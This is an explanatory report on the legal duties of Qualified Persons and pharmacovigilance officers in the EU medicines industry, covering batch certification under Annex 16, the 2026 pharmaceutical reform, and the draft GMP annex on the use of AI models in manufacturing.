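# Legally accountable qualified persons in the EU medicines industry, and whether AI developers could have them

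## The two roles and how they entered EU law

European Union law requires companies that make and sell medicines to appoint two kinds of named expert. A Qualified Person, or QP, certifies each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. A Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance, or QPPV, oversees the company's system for monitoring the safety of its medicines once patients are taking them. Both usually work for the company or one of its contractors, but their core duties come from legislation rather than their employer, and the authorities know who they are.

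It is not obvious whether a named individual who answers to the state makes a company safer than company liability alone. A company that harms patients already risks fines, lawsuits and the loss of its licences. But shareholders bear the fine, often years after the decision, when the managers who made it have moved on, and a rich company can treat it as a cost of business. An individual who may lose their profession or their liberty cannot pass that loss on to others. However, that individual also draws a salary from the firm they are supposed to check, depends on colleagues for information, and may become a scapegoat. The same question applies to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because legislators could require them to have a similar officer.

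### Batches, licences and reports of harm

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), still the main EU statute on medicines for human use, classes a substance as a medicine even if its seller merely presents it as treating or preventing disease. Factories make medicines in batches. A batch is the quantity made in one process, or one series of processes, so that the maker can expect it to be uniform. It might be several hundred thousand tablets pressed from one mixing of powder, or one load of vials from a steriliser. Each pack carries a batch number, so a company can recall one batch and leave the rest on sale.

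Uniformity is not guaranteed, though. Many tests destroy the sample, so nobody can test every tablet, and a sample can miss a local fault. If one corner of the steriliser stays too cool, vials from the other corners will still pass. Regulators therefore also check how the maker produced the medicine. The official standards for this, called good manufacturing practice (GMP), cover premises, equipment, staff and records as well as testing.

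A medicine needs two licences before it reaches a patient. The marketing authorisation covers the product. Authorities grant it only if, after assessing the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy, they find that its benefits outweigh its risks. The Council of the EU's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), the compromise text of the law that will replace the 2001 directive, restates this principle at the start. The manufacturing authorisation covers making or importing medicines. One company may hold both, but often the company that sells a medicine pays another to make it. The QP then works for the holder of the manufacturing authorisation and the QPPV for the holder of the marketing authorisation.

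Pharmacovigilance means collecting and assessing reports of harm from medicines in use, and acting on them. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025) use a broad World Health Organization definition that covers any problem related to a medicine. EU law aims to prevent harm from medicines, including when they are used outside the terms of their marketing authorisation or when people are exposed to them at work.

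This monitoring is needed because clinical trials can miss rare reactions. Suppose a medicine causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, and the company tested it on 3,000 people. The chance that the trials included even one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26 per cent, so they will probably miss the reaction even if everyone involved does their job properly. Once a million people take the medicine, about a hundred will die from it.

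The QP acts before sale and the QPPV after it. A batch may not go on sale until the QP has certified it. The QPPV oversees a system that runs for as long as the medicine is in use, and has no comparable moment of decision. The company must still have a QPPV in place before it sells the first pack. Its application for a marketing authorisation must include proof that it has a QPPV, that person's contact details, and the member state where they live and work. The applicant, not the QPPV, signs the statement that the means to do the job exist.

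### Responsible for a task, punishable for failing at it

Writing about these roles often conflates two meanings of "responsible". A person is responsible for a task when the law assigns it to them, but they are punishable for failing at it only when another rule attaches a consequence to the failure and somebody has the power to apply that rule. In 2001, for instance, the European Parliament and Council wrote that holders of marketing authorisations should be "proactively responsible" for pharmacovigilance, a phrase that assigns work without setting a penalty.

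Personal liability means that the consequence can fall on the individual as well as on the company. It takes four forms.

| Form of liability | Who acts against the person | What the person stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | A prosecutor, before a criminal court | Liberty or money, and a clean record |
| Administrative | A regulator or another public authority | Money, or the right to hold the role |
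| Disciplinary | A professional body, such as a chamber of pharmacists | Good standing, up to the right to practise |
| Civil | An injured patient, or the company itself, suing for damages | Money |

One bad batch can trigger several of these liabilities at once. They differ greatly as threats, because an employer or insurer can often pay civil damages on the person's behalf but cannot serve a prison sentence for them. Criminal and administrative liability make the person answerable to the state. Disciplinary liability does so where the state has given a professional body its powers, but it does not apply to an expert who belongs to no regulated profession. In a civil case, the person usually answers to a private claimant rather than the state. The table omits dismissal because it comes from the employer, although the person may fear it more than everything in the table, and that fear may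 push them to act against what these liabilities encourage.

EU law sets the duties of the QP and the QPPV, but the penalties on individuals are largely national. This is partly because member states must turn a directive into national law, and the Court of Justice held in *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987) that a directive cannot by itself create or aggravate anyone's criminal liability. A national parliament has to do that. A QP who fails in the same duty can therefore face different personal consequences in two member states, so a claim that a QP is "personally liable under EU law" needs to specify which country's statute applies.

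The special rules for Northern Ireland show how much the value of such an expert depends on the state that supervises them. Under the Council of the EU's text, a company selling medicines there may, on certain conditions, rely on a QPPV who lives and works in Great Britain, outside the jurisdiction of EU regulators. In exchange, the European Commission must continuously monitor the United Kingdom's rules on qualified persons, batch release and pharmacovigilance, and whether the British authorities enforce them through inspections, audits and on-the-spot checks. If the Commission finds that protection is no longer essentially equivalent to the EU's, it must notify the United Kingdom and consult it for six months, with a possible three-month extension. It can then suspend the concessions. The named expert's duties add to those of the marketing authorisation holder, which must still ensure the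 quality, safety and efficacy of the medicine.

### From thalidomide to a single code

Accounts of the two roles usually start with thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Grünenthal began selling in 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and the common estimate is that more than 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. Before either of the two EU roles existed, prosecutors charged several of the company's managers and scientists, but the court ended the trial in December 1970 without a verdict.

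The European Economic Community's first directive on medicines, Directive 65/65/EEC of 26 January 1965, required medicines to be authorised before they could be sold. According to the Council of the EU, the legislation aimed from the outset to protect public health and harmonise the internal market for medicines.

The QP role probably did not originate with thalidomide. The harm came from the substance, not from a fault in making it, so a QP checking batches against an approved specification would have had no reason to stop any of them. The case supports testing medicines before authorisation and following up reports of harm afterwards. Following up such reports is the QPPV's field, and the Community took almost three more decades to require a named person for it.

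The QP came first, in Directive 75/319/EEC of 20 May 1975, which obliged every holder of a manufacturing authorisation to have at least one. Trade was a large part of the motive. When the European Parliament and Council later restated the rules, they said that minimum requirements for manufacture and imports would ease the movement of medicines and keep one member state from repeating controls that another had already carried out. In the next recital (one of the numbered reasons that precede a directive's articles), they asked that a person with minimum qualifications supervise manufacture. With such supervision, a regulator in Rome can accept a batch from Lyon without testing it again, provided that someone in France whose qualifications Rome recognises has vouched for it.

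The QP's survival for half a century is weak evidence that personal responsibility makes medicines safer. The member states had a second reason to keep the role, which would hold even if the QP's signature made medicines no safer than the company would have made them anyway.

EU law first required a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) in 1993, although some secondary sources say 2004. Article 21 of Regulation (EEC) No 2309/93, which set up the centralised authorisation procedure and the agency now called EMA, required companies with centrally authorised medicines to have a QPPV permanently at their disposal. Directive 93/39/EEC, also from 1993, introduced the same duty for medicines that member states authorise themselves. The 2004 date probably comes from Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, which replaced the 1993 regulation, repeated the duty and added that the person must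 live in the Community.

By 2001 the rules were spread across eleven directives, many of them heavily amended, and the European Parliament and Council combined them into one code, Directive 2001/83/EC. Its recitals assign supervision of manufacture to a person with the right qualifications, but continuing pharmacovigilance to the holders of marketing authorisations, which are nearly always companies. The code's articles required the company to have a QPPV at its disposal in order to meet its own obligation. From the start, then, the QP was closer to an independent check, and the QPPV was closer to the head of a company function.

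Pharmacovigilance changed most in the following decade. After the Commission carried out a major review of the system, legislators amended the code and the 2004 regulation, chiefly in 2010, with the stated aim of strengthening and rationalising safety monitoring. The changes have applied since July 2012. According to EMA, they gave patients in every member state a legal framework for reporting suspected adverse reactions themselves, and gave representatives of patients and health professionals seats on the EU's pharmacovigilance committee. New guidance, the good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP), replaced an older volume of rules. Its first seven modules, including Module I, which describes the QPPV's role, took effect on 2 July 2012.

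### The 2026 legislation

The EU is replacing the code in full. The Commission proposed the replacement in April 2023, and the Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on 11 December 2025 (EMA, *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*). The Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, and the Official Journal published the two acts on 3 December. *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, lists them as Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649. The directive repeals the 2001 code (InfoEUROPA, *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano*, 2026).

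Both acts enter into force on 23 December 2026, the twentieth day after publication. Their deadlines start to run that day, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028. The Council of the EU's compromise text counts 24 months from entry into force, so the exact date would be 23 December 2028. Member states have the same two years to rewrite their national laws, which contain most of the penalties on individuals.

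A few provisions apply immediately. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) lists regulatory sandboxes (controlled settings for testing products that do not fit the existing rules), a transferable voucher that rewards the development of new antimicrobials, measures against shortages, and closer cooperation with foreign regulators. None of these concerns the QP or the QPPV.

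The compromise text keeps both roles: it provides for batch release by a QP and requires applicants for a marketing authorisation to prove that they have a QPPV. Medicines authorised under the old code will come under the new directive when it applies, without a fresh application, and references to the old code in other laws will count as references to the new directive. Until December 2028, Directive 2001/83/EC as amended still governs both roles, together with the national statutes that implement it and, for centrally authorised medicines, Regulation (EC) No 726/2004.

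## What a Qualified Person must check before a batch is sold

Only a few articles of the current law, Directive 2001/83/EC, cover who may be a QP and what a QP must do. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU's GMP guide on certification and batch release, gives the working detail and has applied since 15 April 2016. It is guidance on interpreting the legal standards, but inspectors work from it, so a QP needs a good reason to depart from it.

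### Who can be a QP

To get a manufacturing authorisation under Article 41 of the directive, a company must have at least one QP at its disposal and give the authority details of the QP and of its products, premises and equipment. The authority's agents check these details before it issues the authorisation. The authority has 90 days to decide, but Article 45 allows it to demand more information about the QP, and the 90-day period is suspended until the applicant supplies it.

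Article 48 requires the company to have a QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The company must notify the authority immediately if it has to replace the QP unexpectedly, and in advance of other changes to its particulars. Article 46 also requires the company to enable the QP to do the job, for example by providing the necessary facilities. These articles don't set a minimum staff or budget for the QP or limit how many batches one person may certify in a day, and they don't give the QP a right to address the company's board.

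The QP needs a university education of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. Article 49 lists twelve basic subjects that the course must cover, including analytical chemistry, microbiology and pharmacognosy (the study of medicinal substances from plants and animals). A course of three and a half years is enough if it is followed by a year of training that includes at least six months in a pharmacy open to the public and a university-level examination. Graduates whose course left out some of the subjects must prove to the authority that they know them adequately.

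Candidates also need two years' practical experience with licensed manufacturers, analysing medicines and active substances and doing the other tests that assure quality. A five-year degree can cut this to one year, and a six-year degree to six months. Article 49 doesn't set an EU examination for QPs or require experience with the kind of product they will certify, so someone who has spent two years testing tablets can meet the conditions for certifying a sterile injection. Annex 16 partly closes this gap. It requires QPs to know in detail the steps they take responsibility for, and they should be able to prove continuous training in the product type and its production.

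Article 48(2) allows a manufacturing authorisation holder who meets these conditions to act as their own QP. For example, a pharmacist who owns a small factory can certify its output. Such an owner bears the whole cost of every batch they refuse, so patients have to depend on the owner's training and on inspectors being able to find the owner's name in the records. Legislators insisted on an expert whom the authorities can identify, but did not require that expert's income to be independent of the sale.

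### The duty for each batch

Article 51 makes the QP responsible for "securing" that the maker has produced and checked each batch of an EU-made medicine in line with national law and the marketing authorisation. Each batch from outside the EU must also be tested in a member state. The tests are a full qualitative analysis (what the product contains), a quantitative analysis of at least all the active substances (how much of each), and every other test that the marketing authorisation makes necessary.

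The QP's signed control reports exempt the batch from repeat tests in other member states. Under agreements with the EU, usually called mutual recognition agreements, manufacturers in some exporting countries work to equivalent standards and carry out the tests, and the QP may rely on those tests. The QP must also ensure that packs sold in the EU carry the required safety features, which let a pharmacist verify that a pack is genuine.

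The duty applies "without prejudice to" the QP's relationship with the company, so the QP can remain an employee.

No individual can observe everything that Article 51 covers. One batch might contain an active substance from China in tablets pressed in Spain and packed in Poland, and the QP's certificate covers every stage. Annex 16 largely explains how a QP can honestly certify work they did not see.

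### From the factory to saleable stock

The European Commission divides batch release into three stages. Staff first follow a defined procedure to check how the batch was made and tested. A Qualified Person then certifies that the batch complies with good manufacturing practice and its marketing authorisation. Finally, the company takes the certification into account and moves the batch into saleable stock or exports it.

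Certification is the only step reserved for the QP, who can therefore block a sale but not order one. Until a QP certifies the batch, it should stay at the site where it was made or be shipped under quarantine to another site that the authority has approved for this. The company needs safeguards against releasing the batch too early, such as separate storage and labels, or a validated computer system that blocks the stock. If the stock is at a different site from the QP, the QP should formally and unambiguously notify that site that the batch has been certified.

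The QP records each certification in a register or equivalent document, which must remain available to the authority's inspectors for at least five years, or longer if national law requires. Annex 16 includes a short model batch certificate that gives the product, the batch number, the destination countries, a statement of compliance, and the QP's name, signature and date. If a defect emerges later, investigators can quickly find the QPs involved and their records. The Commission lists this among the purposes of controlling release.

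There is no equivalent register of refusals. Neither Annex 16 nor the directive's articles on the QP require anyone to tell the authority each time a QP refuses a batch, although the company's other GMP records should show what happened. They also don't stop a company with two QPs from asking one to certify a batch that the other has refused. The value of the veto therefore depends partly on whether the second QP would also refuse and whether an inspector would notice what had happened.

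### Three personal duties and 21 that others may carry out

Before certifying a batch, the QP must personally ensure that the manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that any additional duties under national law have been met, and that the certification is recorded in the register.

A second list of 21 points covers everything that determines the quality of the batch, whereas nothing in the first list concerns the medicine itself. The QP is responsible for these 21 points too, but may delegate the work to trained staff or third parties. The points are grouped by kind below.

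| Subject | Points in Annex 16 | What must be true before the QP signs |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and their origin | 1.7.2, 1.7.6 to 1.7.10 | Documents show the entire supply chain. Ingredients and packaging come from the authorised sources and meet their specifications. The makers of active substances and excipients (the inactive ingredients) followed the GMP that applies to them. Materials comply with the rules on BSE and related diseases. |
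| Sites and contracts | 1.7.3, 1.7.4, 1.7.18, 1.7.19 | Auditors have examined the sites that make and test the medicine and its active substance, and the QP can read their reports. The sites comply with the marketing authorisation. Technical agreements are in place, and the company's programme of self-inspection is active. |
| Making the batch | 1.7.1, 1.7.5, 1.7.11, 1.7.12 | Trained staff followed GMP and the authorised process, and the records are complete. The company's evidence that the process works reliably still holds. |
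| Test results | 1.7.13, 1.7.14 | The finished product meets its specification. Data on how the medicine ages still support certification, and the company has dealt with any commitments it made to regulators about manufacture or testing. |
| Changes and open problems | 1.7.15 to 1.7.17 | The company has evaluated any change to manufacture or testing. Investigations have gone far enough to support certification, and no complaint or recall rules it out. |
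| Packs and transport | 1.7.20, 1.7.21 | Arrangements for shipment are in place, and packs carry their safety features where the law requires them. |

A QP who delegates a task remains responsible for it. The QP will also have to rely on the pharmaceutical quality system, which is the set of procedures, records, training and audits a company uses to control its work. The European Commission accepts this, but expects the QP to have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

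That assurance matters more than any single item on the list. Suppose a company gets each of the 21 points right 99.5 per cent of the time, and that errors occur independently. About 10 per cent of batches (1 − 0.995^21) will then have at least one point wrong. Most of these errors would be harmless, and in real factories errors tend to cluster. But a QP learns little from a checklist with 21 ticks unless they know how often the ticks are wrong. They can find out by reading some complete batch records, watching work in the factory and following up recurring problems. Annex 16 does not specify how much of this they must do, so QPs at two similar plants may know very different amounts about the batches they sign for.

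### Relying on auditors and other QPs

Under the directive, the company, not the QP, must audit the makers and distributors of its active substances, though it may hire someone else to do so. The QP must ensure that the audits have taken place and the reports are available. For third-party audits, Annex 16 adds that the report should describe every audited area accurately and in detail, and that someone should determine whether the site complies with GMP. The QP should ensure that the report has a written final assessment and approval. The QP should also know the outcome of any audit with a critical bearing on quality before certifying the batches concerned. The company decides how often to repeat an audit based on the risk.

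These conditions ensure that the QP will notice a vague or missing report. The QP is less likely to notice that an auditor was careless if the report is well written, because they judge the audit mainly from the report.

Several QPs may also share responsibility for one batch. Every manufacturing site in the EU must have at least one QP. If a site did only part of the work, its QP signs a confirmation that this part complied with GMP and the agreement between the sites, and thereby takes responsibility for it. The QP who certifies the finished batch may rely on such confirmations or assume full responsibility for all stages. All parties must formally agree a document that sets out how responsibility is divided, including who assesses the effect of anything that goes wrong.

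Writing down which QP is responsible for what makes it less likely that each assumes the other has checked. It can also narrow the certifying QP's share of the blame, but they must still ensure that every necessary step took place under an accepted quality system. Factories outside the EU have no QP in the sense of the directive, so a QP who certifies an imported medicine has no counterpart there to share responsibility for its manufacture.

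### When the process has gone wrong

Sometimes a mixer stops for ten minutes, or an analyst departs from the registered test method. The GMP guide calls such a departure a deviation. Under Annex 16, a QP may consider certifying the batch anyway if all of these conditions hold:

- The deviation was unexpected.
- It concerns the manufacturing process or the analytical methods, as the marketing authorisation or GMP lays them down.
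- The active substances, excipients, packaging materials and finished medicine all meet their registered specifications, the limits on which the marketing authorisation rests.
- The company has investigated the deviation thoroughly and corrected its root cause.
- A risk assessment has found that the potential effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible.

The assessment should also consider whether the company needs to add the batch to its stability programme, in which it stores samples and retests them as they age. For biological medicines, which come from living cells or organisms, the assessment should consider that any departure from the approved process could have unexpected effects.

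The QP may not certify a batch that fails its specification. If the limit for an impurity is 0.5 per cent and the batch contains 0.6 per cent, the batch fails, even if every toxicologist in the company thinks 0.6 per cent is harmless. The rule allowing certification despite unexpected deviations also does not cover departures that the company planned. A company that wants to keep working in the new way may need a variation, which is an approved change to the marketing authorisation. A deviation that keeps recurring is hard to call unexpected, and it suggests that nobody has corrected its cause.

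Within these limits the QP has to use judgment, mainly about what counts as negligible, for which Annex 16 gives no figure. The rule also does not fit easily with the law above it, Article 51, which makes the QP responsible for compliance with the marketing authorisation and contains no exception for deviations. In the model certificate, the QP attests "full compliance" and has no space to mention a deviation. The most sensible reading is that handling an unexpected deviation properly is part of GMP, so a batch with one can still comply. But a QP who signs the certificate on that reading is relying on guidance.

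### An invented example: the warm pallet

A Dutch importer receives 20,000 vials of an injectable protein medicine from a factory in a country that has no mutual recognition agreement with the EU. The registered storage temperature is 2 to 8 °C. The vials travelled on four pallets, each with a temperature logger. One logger recorded five hours above 8 °C, with a peak of 13 °C.

Warehouse staff quarantine all four pallets, open a deviation report and send the logger data to the QP. It is reasonable to handle the warm pallet under the deviation rule because Annex 16 treats importation as one of the final stages of manufacture, and the QP should consider transport conditions before certifying.

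The QP first has to decide which samples to test. This factory normally takes samples before dispatch and flies them over in a separate cool box. Annex 16 permits that if the company has justified it scientifically and the samples travel under conditions equivalent to those of the batch. This time the conditions differed because one pallet got warm. Samples from the cool box could pass every test even if the vials on that pallet were damaged, so the QP has a laboratory in the Netherlands test vials from all four pallets.

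Three weeks later, the laboratory reports that every result is within specification. Warmth can make protein clump, and clumped protein makes up 1.1 per cent of the protein in the warm vials and 1.0 per cent in the others, against a limit of 2.0 per cent. The factory supplies a study in which vials kept at 25 °C for three days aged no faster afterwards than vials kept cold. The freight company finds that its staff left the pallet on the tarmac because nobody had booked space in the cold store, and the importer changes the contract so that no shipment can leave without a booking. The risk assessment concludes that the effect of the warming is negligible, but recommends adding vials from the warm pallet to the stability programme because this is a biological medicine.

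The QP reads the file. Some of it they can judge for themselves, but a good deal they have to take on trust.

| Question | What the QP sees | What the QP takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did the factory make the batch properly? | The batch record and the latest audit report | Operators did what they recorded, and the auditor saw the factory as it normally runs |
| How warm did the vials get? | The temperature curve from the logger | The logger was accurate and sat in the warmest part of the pallet |
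| Does the medicine meet its specification? | The laboratory's report | Analysts tested the right vials, and those vials resemble the rest |
| Will the vials last until their expiry date? | A summary of the factory's study | The factory ran the study as it described |
| Has the importer dealt with the cause? | The freight company's explanation and the new contract | Staff at the airport will follow the contract |
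| Is the QP allowed to certify this batch? | The importer's authorisation, the national rules and the register | Very little |

On these facts, the QP is allowed to certify the batch. They sign the certificate, record the certification in the register and notify the warehouse, which lifts the block on the batch.

Small changes to the facts would have led to a refusal. With clumped protein at 2.1 per cent, the batch would have failed its specification and the factory's study would not have mattered. If the cool-box samples had passed while the vials from the warm pallet failed, the result might also have cast doubt on sampling abroad. In that case Annex 16 calls for notifying the authority that supervises the certifying site.

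The decision is harder when every test result is good but the factory has no data on vials stored above 8 °C. The tests show the state of the medicine today, and the expiry date might be two years away. Without those data, nobody could properly conclude in the risk assessment that the effect was negligible, so the QP should refuse to certify the batch. If a vial sells for €100, the importer loses €2 million in sales, and some hospitals may run short. A manager who has seen the passed tests will ask what exactly the QP is worried about. If a test had failed, the QP could point to a rule that requires refusal, but here they must rely on their own judgment to resist the manager's pressure.

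### What the 2026 directive changes

The new directive keeps the QP's core duty almost word for word, along with the rule that the register must be held for at least five years. An owner may still act as their own QP, although the Council of the EU's compromise text expressly limits this to natural persons. Under a new rule, the QP will have to live and work in the EU. Annex 16 already requires certification within the EU, but Article 48 of the old code has no residence rule.

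The conditions of qualification are now in an annex. The compromise text prints a revised version followed by what looks like the old one, so the published wording is needed to confirm which applies. The revised version adds biomedical engineering, biotechnology and chemical engineering to the list of degrees and drops pharmacognosy from the compulsory subjects. The two years' experience would have to give the candidate sufficient knowledge of manufacture, supply chains, quality systems and regulatory processes as well as testing, which is closer to what a QP relies on when signing. The authority could reduce the two years by one at most, so a graduate of a six-year course would need a year's experience instead of six months. A trade notice, *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, concluded that the conditions "do not bring a real relief". That seems fair, since the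 new text widens the choice of degree but requires broader experience.

The company and the QP will both have to ensure that this experience suits the types of product the QP certifies. At present, a specialist in tablets can certify injections. Member states' authorities may also set up procedures to verify a QP's qualifications. The company will have to give the QP all the necessary resources and access to premises, whereas the old code mentions "facilities". If a member state suspends a QP during proceedings, the suspension will apply to every manufacturing authorisation concerned.

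The largest addition concerns decentralised manufacturing, where some manufacturing or testing happens at sites away from the main factory, such as a hospital that completes a personalised medicine close to the patient. These sites will not need their own manufacturing authorisation. They will register with the authority and work under the responsibility of the central site's QP, who must supervise them, audit them regularly, visit them periodically and confirm in writing that the company has verified their compliance with GMP. The QP's resources must match the number of sites and their activity. This will matter because spending two days a year at each of 40 hospitals would take up 80 of a QP's working days.

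The QP will also have to report directly to regulators about decentralised sites. They must send the local authority a yearly notice of changes at the site, and report immediately any change that may affect quality or safety. The QP and the marketing authorisation holder must both inform the authorities without undue delay of any situation that affects the quality or safety of medicines made or tested there. Under Articles 41 to 51 of the old code, the company informs the authorities. At decentralised sites, the QP will have a legal duty to tell the regulator things that their employer might prefer to keep quiet. The Council's text contains no such general duty for batches from ordinary factories.

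### The draft annex on artificial intelligence

The new directive leaves the details of GMP to further rules and guidelines. The Commission now publishes the guidelines, but in future EMA will draw them up in agreement with the Commission. Draft Annex 22 would be the first part of the GMP guide devoted to AI. At present companies rely on Annex 11, which covers computerised systems. The Commission last revised it substantially in 2011, before machine learning was a concern, as European Pharmaceutical Review points out. Under Annex 11, a system used to certify batches electronically should let only QPs certify them and should record who did.

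EMA's working group of inspectors wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an international association of medicines inspectorates. The Commission opened a consultation on 7 July 2025 (RAPS, *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*) and closed it on 7 October. Sabine Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that the consultation drew many comments. On 30 June 2026, EMA began a two-day workshop on generative AI in medicines manufacturing to inform the text. The first topic in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) was how regulators might accept adaptive and probabilistic models, with a speaker from the industry federation EFPIA.

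The software consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) found no final version of Annex 22 in August, so the annex remains a draft. According to the software company Scilife, the inspectors' work plan has a target of the last quarter of 2026 for giving the Commission a final text, but this is not a date for publication or entry into effect. Judging by the workshop, the annex's limits on generative AI could still change.

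According to the blog guide *Annex 22* (2025), the consultation version covers only static, deterministic models, meaning models that do not keep learning in use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft advises against using other kinds, including large language models, in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows language models in less critical work if qualified and trained staff take responsibility for whether the output is fit for use.

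The draft also covers companies that test a model less thoroughly because they expect a person reviewing its output to catch its mistakes. Such a company should define the reviewer's responsibility, monitor their training and performance as it would for any other manual task, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the reviewer may have to check every output.

No model could become a QP under this draft or either directive, because the law requires a person with a degree and practical experience. A model could still affect what the QP sees. Suppose software sorts 300 deviation reports, marks 290 as minor and passes ten to the QP. The QP can then rely on the quality system with good reason only if someone knows how often the software wrongly marks a serious deviation as minor. If the company had tested the software less because people review its output, the draft would also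 require it to monitor how well those reviewers perform. Under Annex 16, QPs should be able to prove their training, but nobody has to measure how often they certify a batch they should have refused.

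## What the person responsible for pharmacovigilance must do

The QPPV is responsible for the staff, databases, contracts and procedures through which a company learns that its medicine may be harming people and decides what to do about it. Batches do not need the QPPV's signature before release.

### The law and the guidance

Article 104 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires a marketing authorisation holder to have an appropriately qualified QPPV "permanently and continuously" at its disposal, the same phrase that Article 48 uses for the QP. The QPPV is responsible for establishing and maintaining the company's pharmacovigilance system. They must live and work in the EU or, under separate agreements, in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Article 21 of Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 applies the same duties to centrally authorised medicines.

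The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) adds binding detail. For example, the company must give the QPPV enough authority to influence its quality system and pharmacovigilance work. Module I of GVP explains how to comply. Romania's medicines agency, NAMMD, adopted the module through *Decision No. 15/22.04.2013* (2013), which includes an English version. Module I uses "shall" for legal requirements and "should" for guidance, and most of the QPPV's specific tasks are written with "should".

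In July 2025 the Commission amended the implementing regulation through Regulation (EU) 2025/1466. According to a note on the legal news site Mondaq, the changes include stricter requirements on outsourcing, quality management and data; some applied from 12 August 2025 and the rest from 12 February 2026. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported that EMA has since updated its guideline on pharmacovigilance inspections to match the new rules on subcontractors. EMA also planned a revised Module I for the second quarter of 2026 and a revised Module II, on the master file, for the fourth, according to slides by its Priya Bahri. Anyone who needs the exact wording of a task should check the latest revision.

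### One person for the whole system

Each pharmacovigilance system has only one QPPV, who must be a natural person. A company may run several systems, for instance a separate one for vaccines. One person may also be the QPPV for several companies, and a company may hire a contractor for the role. The only limit in Module I is that the QPPV must be able to fulfil all the obligations. A contractor's QPPV who serves 12 small companies with ten medicines each would have less than two days per medicine in a year of 220 working days, before any inspections or calls at night.

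The company describes its system in a pharmacovigilance system master file. This covers the company's organisation, databases, procedures and subcontracts, and authorities can require the company to supply a copy within seven days. It must also contain the QPPV's contact details, a summary of their CV, the arrangements for their absence, and proof that they have registered with EudraVigilance, the EU database of suspected adverse reactions. The QPPV should have enough authority to verify that the file matches how the system works. The company remains fully responsible for the file's accuracy.

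The QPPV should also have an overview of the safety profile of every medicine in the system. That includes new safety concerns, any conditions regulators attached to the marketing authorisation, the results of safety studies an authority has requested, and measures to reduce risk, such as a compulsory pregnancy test before treatment.

To keep this overview, the QPPV depends on other people passing on what they know. Module I therefore gives the company several duties towards the QPPV:

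- The QPPV should be able to see all the information that they themselves consider relevant, including clinical trials and data from business partners.
- The company should arrange for the QPPV to get data from its adverse reaction database at any hour, even if that means having a database specialist on call.
- Managers should announce pharmacovigilance audits to the QPPV and share the plans for correcting what the auditors find. The QPPV should also be able to trigger an audit.
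- A company that plans to buy another company or its products should tell the QPPV as early as possible, and the QPPV should have the authority to request changes to the contract's clauses on safety data.

The right of access is the most valuable of these, because it doesn't leave a manager to decide what the QPPV needs to know. But a QPPV can't request a document they have never heard of. If a research team in another country stops a trial early and tells nobody, the right won't help until someone mentions the trial.

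The QPPV's authority depends on the type of decision. They should have sufficient authority over the content of risk management plans, in which a company sets out a medicine's known and possible risks and how it will study and reduce them. They should also take part in reviewing and signing off the protocols of certain safety studies, and be able to change the pharmacovigilance system. For regulatory action, such as a new warning or an urgent restriction, Module I calls only for the QPPV's "input".

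### Deputies, delegation and medical knowledge

The QPPV is the single contact point on pharmacovigilance for EMA and the national authorities, 24 hours a day, and also a contact point for inspections. The company must have back-up procedures for when the QPPV is away. An authority that uses the QPPV's contact details should then reach the deputy, and the QPPV should make sure the deputy has all the necessary information.

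The QPPV may delegate specific tasks to trained people under supervision, and should document the delegation. For example, one expert might follow the safety of the company's heart medicines and another its vaccines. The QPPV must still oversee the system and keep an overview of all the medicines. The company keeps ultimate responsibility for pharmacovigilance even if it outsources work or the role of QPPV itself.

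The company must ensure that the QPPV has adequate theoretical and practical knowledge of pharmacovigilance. The law does not require the QPPV to be a doctor, but if they lack basic medical training, a medically trained person must assist them, and the company must document this. The QPPV should also have expertise in pharmaceutical sciences, epidemiology and biostatistics, or access to people who do. Relying on other people's expertise is sensible in a role that covers so many subjects, but it means a QPPV may have to choose between two experts without being able to check either one's reasoning.

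### Appointed by the company, recorded by EMA

The company must give the QPPV's name and contact details to the national authorities and EMA. EMA's *New Organisation First User EU QPPV/RP or Change of EU QPPV/RP* (2024) sets out the registration procedure. A company that changes its QPPV should notify EMA within ten calendar days and send a letter signed by the new QPPV, the former one and a more senior person at headquarters. The letter must confirm that the new QPPV lives in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. EMA also asks for a copy of the person's identity document, a signed declaration form, and a statement that the company has someone trained to submit data.

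A company registering its first QPPV must also supply an extract from the trade register, proof of a marketing authorisation or an application for one, and evidence that at least one user, who need not be the QPPV, has passed EMA's tests on submitting data.

These documents establish who the QPPV is and where they live, but not whether they are good at pharmacovigilance. Under Module I, the company judges that, and should review the candidate's degrees, experience and knowledge of EU rules before appointing them. An inspector may later disagree with the company's choice, when the person is already doing the job.

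The law is stricter about who can be a QP than about who can be a QPPV. It prescribes a QP's degree and experience, and the authority checks the QP's details in advance. The law sets no comparable conditions for a QPPV, so a company could appoint a recent graduate if it were prepared to defend that choice to an inspector. The stricter rules exclude some unqualified people, but they don't measure judgment, so a QP with all the required diplomas may still judge a difficult batch poorly.

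If the former QPPV can't sign the letter, the company must explain why. EMA may also contact the former QPPV to clarify the change. This could give a QPPV whom the company forced out a chance to speak to the regulator, although the stated purpose is to keep EudraVigilance accurate. EMA does not publish QPPVs' names, so patients can't look up who is responsible for a medicine.

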